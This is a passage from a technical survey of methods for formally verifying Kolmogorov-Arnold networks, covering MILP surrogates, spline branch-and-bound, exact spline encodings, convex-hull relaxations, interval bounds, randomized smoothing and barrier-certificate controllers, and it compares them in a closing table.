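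Shi and colleagues tested classifiers of small colour images, in which each pixel value could change by up to $1/255$ of its range. They excluded images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack had succeeded. The table shows how many of 100 remaining images each method verified within five minutes. The method in the middle column uses a version of the older rule and always splits at the midpoint.

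| Activation | Layers × nodes | No splitting | Older rule, midpoints | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The improvement is largest for the sine, the only one of these functions that oscillates repeatedly, which is encouraging for learned activations. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of neuron. With the new rule and midpoint splits, the smaller sine network reaches 56 images, and splitting at the precomputed points instead adds four.

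Splitting also greatly raised the counts on image transformers, which contain products and divisions as well as ReLUs. In one model the count rose from 3 to 72, but splitting only the ReLUs already gave 70, so splitting the curved functions added little there. Splitting made no difference on two of the eight networks for handwritten digits. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose.

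### Fitting before or splitting during the search

Fitting in advance gives the MILP a fixed set of breakpoints that can be reused for many properties of the same network. The solver can branch on these breakpoints but cannot add more. GenBaB can keep dividing an interval, and does so only where the current property requires it. But most of its work applies to only that property, and each split creates two subproblems that both contain the rest of the network.

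GenBaB's lookup tables suit networks that use a few functions many times. In the weather-forecasting KAN, each of the 2,784 curves would need its own table. Building them all would take 38 to 87 hours on one machine at the speeds measured for the sigmoid and sine models, although the calculations could run in parallel. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that their fitting method could provide better branching points for GenBaB. For instance, the breakpoint in the two-piece row of the existing trade-off table for a curve is a natural first place to split.

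Schwartz and colleagues leave further comparisons with other verifiers to future work, so it is unclear which approach is faster on KANs. Fitting in advance seems better suited to many questions about one network, while splitting seems better suited to a few difficult questions in which only some units matter.

### When refinement must end

The margin $m$ is the distance between the true maximum $y^*$ and the limit $c$. If $m$ is positive, refinement eventually settles the property. This happens once $2\delta + \gamma < m$, where the solver runs until its proven bound exceeds its best solution by at most $\gamma$.

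If $y^*$ is below $c$, the $2\delta$ margin result guarantees a proof. If $y^*$ is above $c$, the best solution's output is at least $y^* - \gamma$. The original network's output at the same input is at most $2\delta$ lower, so it still exceeds $c$, which confirms the violation.

This guarantee requires the loop to make $\delta$ as small as necessary, so the loop must refine any unit whose error keeps $\delta$ large. It also requires the solver to maximize the output. If the solver stops at the first output just above $c$, the counterexample can be spurious in every round, even when real violations exist.

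In the example with $c = 0.35$, the margin $m$ is 0.0167 and $\delta = 1/(4k^2)$ with $k$ pieces. Six is the smallest $k$ for which $2\delta$ is below the margin, and the table shows that the proof succeeds with six pieces. The number of pieces needed grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so lowering the limit $c$ to 0.3334 could require up to 87. There is no similar guarantee for running time, because each MILP can take exponentially long.

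If the limit is exactly $\tfrac13$, the margin is zero and the loop never ends. At $x = \tfrac23$ the chord surrogate is never below the curve, and the error variable can add $e$, so the computed bound is always at least $\tfrac13 + e$. Testing the network does not help, because no real violation exists. GenBaB has the same difficulty when the true minimum of $h$ is zero, because the subproblem that contains this minimum can never have a positive lower bound.

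Some properties with zero margin are still provable. The five-piece model of $\psi$ with a restricted error sign gave the exact range $[-3, 3]$, because the extremes lie at points where the surrogate is exact. The MILP for a ReLU network has no fitting error, so it can also settle such properties in exact arithmetic.

The margin is unknown in advance, so the loop needs a stopping rule. It can stop when the largest output found for the real network is close enough to the proven upper bound, and then report both. With six pieces, these values are 0.332 and 0.342 in the example. The network satisfies any limit of 0.342 or more and violates any limit below 0.332, while limits between the two remain undecided.

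## Methods that avoid or replace the surrogate

Refinement leaves some limits undecided because of the surrogates' fitting error. A verifier can avoid this error by giving the solver the trained activation curves directly, or by working with a network that has no curved activations. Other methods run faster by dropping the mixed-integer program, but their bounds are looser or their guarantees apply only to a simpler network.

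### Encoding the spline exactly

Karia, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, write a trained KAN as a mixed-integer nonlinear program to find the inputs that minimize its output. Such a program may contain curved constraints and integer variables. The minimum is also the lower end of the output range a verifier needs.

Their encoding follows the recursion that defines B-splines. Let $t_0 < t_1 < \cdots$ be the grid points. The binary variable $B_{g,0}$ equals 1 if the unit's input $z$ lies between $t_g$ and $t_{g+1}$, and exactly one of these variables is 1. The basis functions of degree $r$ follow from those of degree $r-1$:

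$$B_{g,r} = \frac{z - t_g}{t_{g+r} - t_g}\,B_{g,r-1} + \frac{t_{g+r+1} - z}{t_{g+r+1} - t_{g+1}}\,B_{g+1,r-1}.$$

For example, with grid points 0, 1, 2 and 3 and input $z = 1.5$, only $B_{1,0}$ is 1, so $B_{0,1} = B_{1,1} = 0.5$ and $B_{0,2} = 0.75 \cdot 0.5 + 0.75 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$. The spline's output is the sum of the highest-degree basis functions, each multiplied by its trained coefficient.

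Every step of the recursion multiplies $z$ by another variable, so the constraints are quadratic. Each unit's SiLU term stays in the program as a nonlinear function. The solver, SCIP, encloses these curved constraints in convex regions, then shrinks the regions by branching on continuous variables as well as binary ones. A cubic spline with $G$ grid cells needs $G + 6$ binary variables, six of them for extra cells beyond the trained range.

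The program has no fitting error, so its optimum is exact up to the solver's tolerances. But as published it isn't a sound verifier, because Karia and colleagues take each unit's input range from training. They also require the highest-degree basis functions to add up to 1, which they do only on the trained grid, so the program excludes every input that takes a unit off its grid. This is reasonable when searching for a good design, since the model has no data there. To use the program for a proof, one would first have to show, for instance by IBP, that every unit stays on its grid.

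Karia and colleagues trained 86 KANs on two standard test functions, the "peaks" function with two inputs and the Rosenbrock function with three, five or ten inputs. They ran SCIP on a laptop with a two-hour limit per network. All mean times below are geometric.

| Inputs | Solved within two hours | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 of 23 | 182 s |
| 3 | 16 of 23 | 453 s |
| 5 | 10 of 21 | 1,408 s |
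| 10 | 3 of 19 | 4,993 s |

The number of units affects solve time most. With three inputs and one hidden layer, SCIP took 36 seconds for two hidden nodes, 151 for three, 3,459 for four and 5,038 for five, and it did not finish with six or more. The largest network it solved with the standard formulation had two inputs, ten hidden nodes and 30 units, and took an hour. Finer grids have a weaker effect, with an increase from 3 to 27 grid points in a small two-input network raising the time from 5 to 210 seconds.

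Additional inequalities helped little. One set uses the fact that each basis function is nonzero on only a few neighbouring cells. With it, the solver solved two more networks, but the mean time rose from 800 to 1,235 seconds because the extra constraints slow down the easy cases.

How KANs compare with ordinary ReLU networks depends on whether the goal is design or verification. On the three-input Rosenbrock function, whose true minimum is 0, the best KAN gave a minimum of 0.0009 after 52 minutes. A ReLU network with 16 hidden nodes gave $-519$ in a hundredth of a second. A larger one, with two hidden layers of 64 nodes, was still unsolved after two hours, with its minimum somewhere between $-707.5$ and $-6.1$. The $-519$ result is useless for design work but correct for verification, because it is the true minimum of that network. The ReLU networks' test errors were at least 5,000 times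 larger than the KAN's, and Karia and colleagues did not tune the ReLU networks, so the experiment does not compare solving times at equal accuracy. They do conclude that ordinary networks are the better choice above five inputs.

### The convex hull of a polynomial unit

Li, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Convexification of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks with Polynomial Functional Forms*, enclose the graph of each polynomial unit in a KAN in its convex hull and use no binary variables. The lower edge of the hull is the convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the unit, and the upper edge is the concave envelope.

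Their algorithm adapts the Graham scan, a classical method for finding the convex hull of points in a plane. To find the lower edge, the original scan joins neighbouring points from left to right and checks that the slopes never decrease. For example, in the zigzag through $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$, the first segment has slope 1 and the second has slope $-1$, so the scan drops $(1,1)$ and joins $(0,0)$ directly to $(2,0)$. It later drops $(3,1)$ for the same reason, which leaves the flat line at height 0.

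The continuous version replaces points with stretches on which the curve is convex, and segments with bitangents. A bitangent is a line that touches the curve on two of these stretches and lies below it on both.

1. Find the roots of the second derivative and use them to locate the convex stretches. An end of the interval where the curve is concave counts as a stretch of length zero.
2. Join each stretch to the next with a bitangent.
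3. If a new bitangent is no steeper than the previous one, drop the stretch between them and join the two outer stretches instead. Repeat this check until the slopes increase from left to right.

The envelope follows the remaining bitangents between the points where they touch the curve, and follows the curve everywhere else.

To find a bitangent, the algorithm searches for its slope. On a stretch $I$, the highest line of slope $s$ below the polynomial $p$ is

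$$s\,z - p_I^*(s), \qquad p_I^*(s) = \max_{z \in I}\,\big(s\,z - p(z)\big).$$

Li and colleagues prove that the lines for two separate stretches coincide at exactly one slope, and that comparing their heights at any other slope shows in which direction to continue. Repeated halving therefore finds the bitangent. (The printed algorithm returns $s\,z + p_I^*(s)$, but their lemma has the minus sign, which is correct.)

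The earlier unit $\psi(z) = (3z - z^3)/2$ on $[-2, 2]$ has two convex stretches, the interval $[-2, 0]$ and the single point 2. Their bitangent is the horizontal line at height $-1$, which touches the curve at $z = -1$ and $z = 2$. The convex envelope follows $\psi$ from $-2$ to $-1$, then stays at $-1$. By symmetry, the concave envelope stays at 1 until $z = 1$, then follows $\psi$. These two bounds give the exact range of $\psi(z) - z$, which is $[-3, 3]$. The three-piece surrogate with an error variable gave $[-3.565, 3.565]$ and needed two binary variables.

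For a whole network, Li and colleagues compute each node's interval by IBP, using the exact range of every polynomial. They then require each node's value to lie between the sum of the incoming convex envelopes and the sum of the concave ones. These constraints give a single convex program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Its bounds contain the true range but can be loose when several units share an input. For example, the small KAN $y = x^2 - 4(x - \tfrac12)^2$ on $[0, 1]$ has a true maximum of $\tfrac13$, but the hulls give an upper bound of 0.5625 because the hull of $x^2$ extends up to its chord.

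Splitting the input interval closes such gaps. The upper bound is 0.25 on $[0, \tfrac12]$ and 0.391 on $[\tfrac12, 1]$. Splitting the second half again gives bounds of 0.348 and 0.313, so solving five convex programs proves that $y \le 0.35$. As with any method that splits the inputs, the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Without any splitting, the relaxation gives the exact minimum for networks whose output is an increasing or decreasing function of a sum of polynomials, each with its own input. IBP with exact unit ranges gives the same minimum for these networks, since no value feeds more than one unit. The theorem also states that the relaxed and original models have the same minimizing inputs. This is false when inputs tie for the minimum, though the error does not affect the bound. For example, on $[-2, 2]$ the polynomial $(x^2 - 1)^2$ reaches its minimum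 of zero only at $-1$ and $1$, but its convex envelope is zero everywhere between them.

In computational tests, Li and colleagues obtained bounds often comparable to those of leading global solvers and sometimes orders of magnitude tighter. Computing the envelope of one polynomial takes time roughly proportional to the square of its degree. A proof would require lowering each bitangent slightly to cover rounding in the search, and using a safe bound from the convex solver instead of its approximate optimum.

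Li and colleagues restrict the method to polynomials and describe B-splines as less convenient. But the scan requires only a smooth curve with finitely many convex stretches, and a cubic spline meets that condition.

### Networks made of straight pieces

If a network is trained with piecewise linear activations, such as splines of degree one, its MILP encoding is exact and needs no surrogate. In *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) give explicit constructions for converting a piecewise linear Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) into a ReLU network and back.

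The first direction can be seen from the earlier formula that writes a unit with $k$ pieces as a line plus $k - 1$ shifted ReLUs. Conversely, $w \max(0, z)$ has two pieces, so each weight of a ReLU network can become a KAN unit that applies the ReLU and then multiplies by the weight.

A complete verifier for ReLU networks can then decide every property of the KAN, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. However, the ReLU network is large. A network shaped like the weather-forecasting KAN, with five pieces per unit, becomes a ReLU network with 11,136 ReLUs, plus one per node to carry the linear parts. The per-node ReLUs need no binary variables, because a suitable shift keeps them always active.

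Piecewise linear activations may fit the training data less well than smooth ones, but that loss appears as ordinary test error and does not weaken the proof. An engineer who has already built a surrogate network can also deploy it in place of the original. The mixed-integer program then needs no error variables, and the global error bound $\delta$ limits how much the network's behaviour has changed.

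The difficulty of an exact proof depends partly on how many cases the solver may have to distinguish. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network follows a single linear formula. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) determines how fast the maximum number of regions grows with $k$. An earlier bound by Schoots and colleagues multiplied the $k$ choices of every unit, which also counts impossible combinations. All units leaving a node have the same input, so their breakpoints cut the input space along parallel lines.

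A layer with $p$ inputs, $q$ outputs and $k$ pieces per unit has at most $(q(k-1) + 1)^p$ regions. With two inputs, two outputs and three pieces per unit, the maximum is 25, compared with $3^4 = 81$ from the earlier bound. If the units leaving each node also share their breakpoints, the maximum falls to $3^2 = 9$.

In a deep network, each layer adds the smallest width so far to the exponent of $k$. For one output of the weather-forecasting KAN, the exponent is $168 + 16 = 184$ instead of 2,704. When no hidden layer is narrower than the number of inputs $d$, the maximum for $T$ layers grows like $k^{dT}$. Su and Liu construct networks that reach this rate even with shared breakpoints.

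Shared breakpoints would also make the MILP much smaller. If all the units leaving a node bend at the same points, they can use the same shifted ReLUs with different coefficients. The encoding then needs $k - 1$ binary variables per node instead of per unit. For the weather-forecasting KAN with five pieces, that reduces the number of binary variables from 11,136 to 736. However, shared breakpoints would fit each curve less closely, so a surrogate would need more of them for the same error.

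Su and Liu also compare KANs with ReLU networks that have the same number of parameters $\Lambda$. With two inputs and two layers, the maximum number of regions grows like $\Lambda^4$ for the KAN and $\Lambda^2$ for the ReLU network (which has two hidden layers and a linear output). A verifier can therefore face many more cases with a KAN. However, earlier work that Su and Liu cite found that the expected number of regions along a line in the input space of a randomly initialized network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Branch-and-bound also discards many regions at once without visiting them.

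### Interval bounds on splines

IBP can also certify a classifier without a MILP. *KAN-Robust-Bench* certifies a classification if the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all other scores.

This comparison is stricter than necessary. Suppose two scores are $z + 0.5$ and $z$, with $z$ in $[-1, 1]$. Their ranges $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[-1, 1]$ overlap, although the first score is always higher by 0.5. In a KAN, the verifier can subtract the two last-layer units that leave the same node, then bound the difference as a single unit. This needs no binary variables and, in this example, gives a difference of exactly 0.5.

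The benchmark includes three KAN-based image classifiers trained with a loss function that rewards narrow IBP intervals. It defines IBP-certified accuracy as the share of test images that IBP certifies, but reports no values. Its attacks on these models give upper limits on that accuracy, because no attack within the permitted distance can change a certified classification. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the strongest attack at a distance of 8/255 per pixel value left accuracies of 9, 12 and 16 percent, so IBP-certified accuracy at that distance can be no higher. Even at 0.01, less than the 4/255 used in training, a simple one-step attack left only 32 to 44 percent.

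The certified accuracies that *KAN-Robust-Bench* does report come from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. If one class wins by a large margin, small changes to the image cannot alter the result. At a distance of 8/255, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59, 65 and 80 percent for the three classifiers. These figures are not comparable with the IBP limits because they apply to the voting procedure rather than the KAN alone, and they measure distance over the whole image. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, which is 55 times the certified distance.

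The smoothing certificates are also statistically weak. Each one relies on 64 noisy copies, and the published formulas treat the observed vote shares as the true probabilities. Even if all 64 copies agree, the winning class can only be said, with 99.9 percent confidence, to have a probability of at least 0.90. At the benchmark's noise level of 0.25, this certifies a distance of about 0.32, but the reported average for the best classifier is 1.18. The accuracies at 8/255 are probably less affected, because that distance requires a probability of only 0.55.

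### When two evaluations are enough

As explained earlier, if every unit in a KAN is an increasing function, two evaluations give its exact output range, regardless of the network's size. One evaluation sets all inputs to their lower limits, and the other sets them all to their upper limits.

Some units may be decreasing. Each path from an input to the output then raises or lowers the output as the input increases, depending on how many decreasing units the path contains. If all paths from an input act in the same direction, the output is monotone in that input, and the verifier can choose which end of the input's range to use in each of the two evaluations. If they act in different directions, the output's minimum or maximum may not be at either end of that range.

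A B-spline never decreases if its coefficients never decrease from left to right, which is easy to check. Adding the SiLU term can break this property, because SiLU decreases for inputs below about $-1.28$, with a slope as low as $-0.1$. With positive weights $w_b$ and $w_s$, the unit is still increasing if $w_s$ times the smallest slope of the spline is at least $0.1\,w_b$.

A network that is not monotone everywhere can still be monotone on a small box. In the network $y = x^2 - 4(x - \tfrac12)^2$, both terms increase on $[0, \tfrac12]$, so evaluating the network at the two endpoints gives the exact range $[-1, \tfrac14]$. A verifier that splits the input box can test each part for monotonicity and solve an optimization problem only where the test fails.

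### Treating the network as a polynomial

A spline is a polynomial on each grid cell, so a KAN without SiLU terms is a polynomial in its inputs once the cell of every unit is fixed. A safety property then becomes a polynomial inequality. *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber, 2025) proposes using this structure to verify KANs with algebraic geometry.

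Algebraic methods can in principle decide such inequalities exactly, but they scale poorly. Cubic units in $T$ layers produce polynomials of degree up to $3^T$ (27 for three layers), and the number of cell combinations also rises quickly with the number of units. The SiLU term is not a polynomial, so the method would have to omit it in training or approximate it. Heiderich and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

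GloroKAN is a training method that estimates a KAN's local Lipschitz constants from its splines and uses them to make the network more robust. These estimates are approximate, so they can be used to prove robustness only if they are guaranteed to be upper bounds on the true constants.

### Replacing units with formulas

In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) simplify the network before verifying it. They aim to prove that a machine controlled by a KAN never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the machine's state that is at most zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing as the machine moves. Since $B$ starts at or below zero and only decreases, the machine can't reach an unsafe state.

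Their tool, KAN4CBC, trains one KAN as the controller and another as the certificate. It removes nodes whose incoming or outgoing curves stay below a threshold and replaces each remaining spline with a formula such as a sine or an exponential, fitting its scale and shift. The solver dReal then searches for a state that violates one of the three conditions. If it finds one, the tool adds nearby states to the training data and trains again. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the conditions hold.

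This guarantee covers the simplified controller. In a regression example of the replacement step, the target $\sin(\pi x) + \pi e^y$ becomes $\sin(3.14x) + 3.14e^y$, an approximation. The certificate's splines can be replaced safely because any function with the three properties is a valid certificate, but replacing the controller's splines changes the machine's commands. The proof therefore applies if the engineer deploys the formula that the tool returns as the controller.

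To cover the original spline controller, the verifier would need a proven bound on how much its commands differ from the simplified controller's. Suppose $B$ falls at a rate of at least 0.1 everywhere under the simplified controller, and changing the command by one unit changes this rate by at most 2. Then any controller whose commands always differ from the simplified controller's by less than 0.05 is also safe. Zhang, Lv and colleagues do not calculate such a margin.

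The experiments covered eight systems with two to nine state variables, and each tool had an hour per system. KAN4CBC succeeded on all eight. FOSSIL 2.0 and nncontroller, which use ordinary networks, succeeded on three and one, respectively. Training took most of the time, from about two to 43 minutes, while dReal needed less than 46 seconds in total on every system. The KANs were small, with at most 25 units before pruning and a single hidden node for the system with nine variables.

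The comparison favours the KANs, because all the tools used the same number of nodes and a KAN has more trained parameters than an ordinary network of the same shape. With two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, a KAN has about 150 parameters at the settings used, while an ordinary network has 21. Larger ordinary networks might have succeeded on more systems, although they would have been harder for the solver to check. FOSSIL 2.0 was faster than KAN4CBC on two of the three systems it solved.

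### Comparison

The first row of the table is the surrogate method of Schwartz and colleagues. The fourth column gives the largest network reported or, for mainly theoretical work, the main limit on size.

| Method | Approximation error | Binary variables | Largest network or main limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates with error variables | Up to $e$ per unit | $k - 1$ per unit | 2,784 units | Sound, if the error bounds hold between sample points |
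| Exact spline encoding | None | $G + 6$ per cubic unit | 30 units, in an hour | Exact within solver tolerances, once the intervals are proven |
| Convex hulls of polynomial units | Gap between hull and curve | None | Number of splits needed | Sound, once the bounds cover rounding |
| Piecewise linear KAN | None | $k - 1$ per unit, or per node if breakpoints are shared | Up to about $k^{dT}$ regions | Sound and complete in exact arithmetic |
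| IBP | Ignores dependence between units | None | Image classifiers, without certified accuracies | Sound, if the range of each unit is proven |
| Randomized smoothing | Sampling error | None | Image classifiers | Statistical, for the voting procedure only |
| Two evaluations | None | None | No practical limit | Exact, for monotone networks |
| Polynomial algebra | None without SiLU | None, but many cell combinations | Degree up to $3^T$ for cubic units | Exact in principle |
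| Formulas checked by dReal | None for the formula | None | 25 units before pruning | Sound for the simplified controller |
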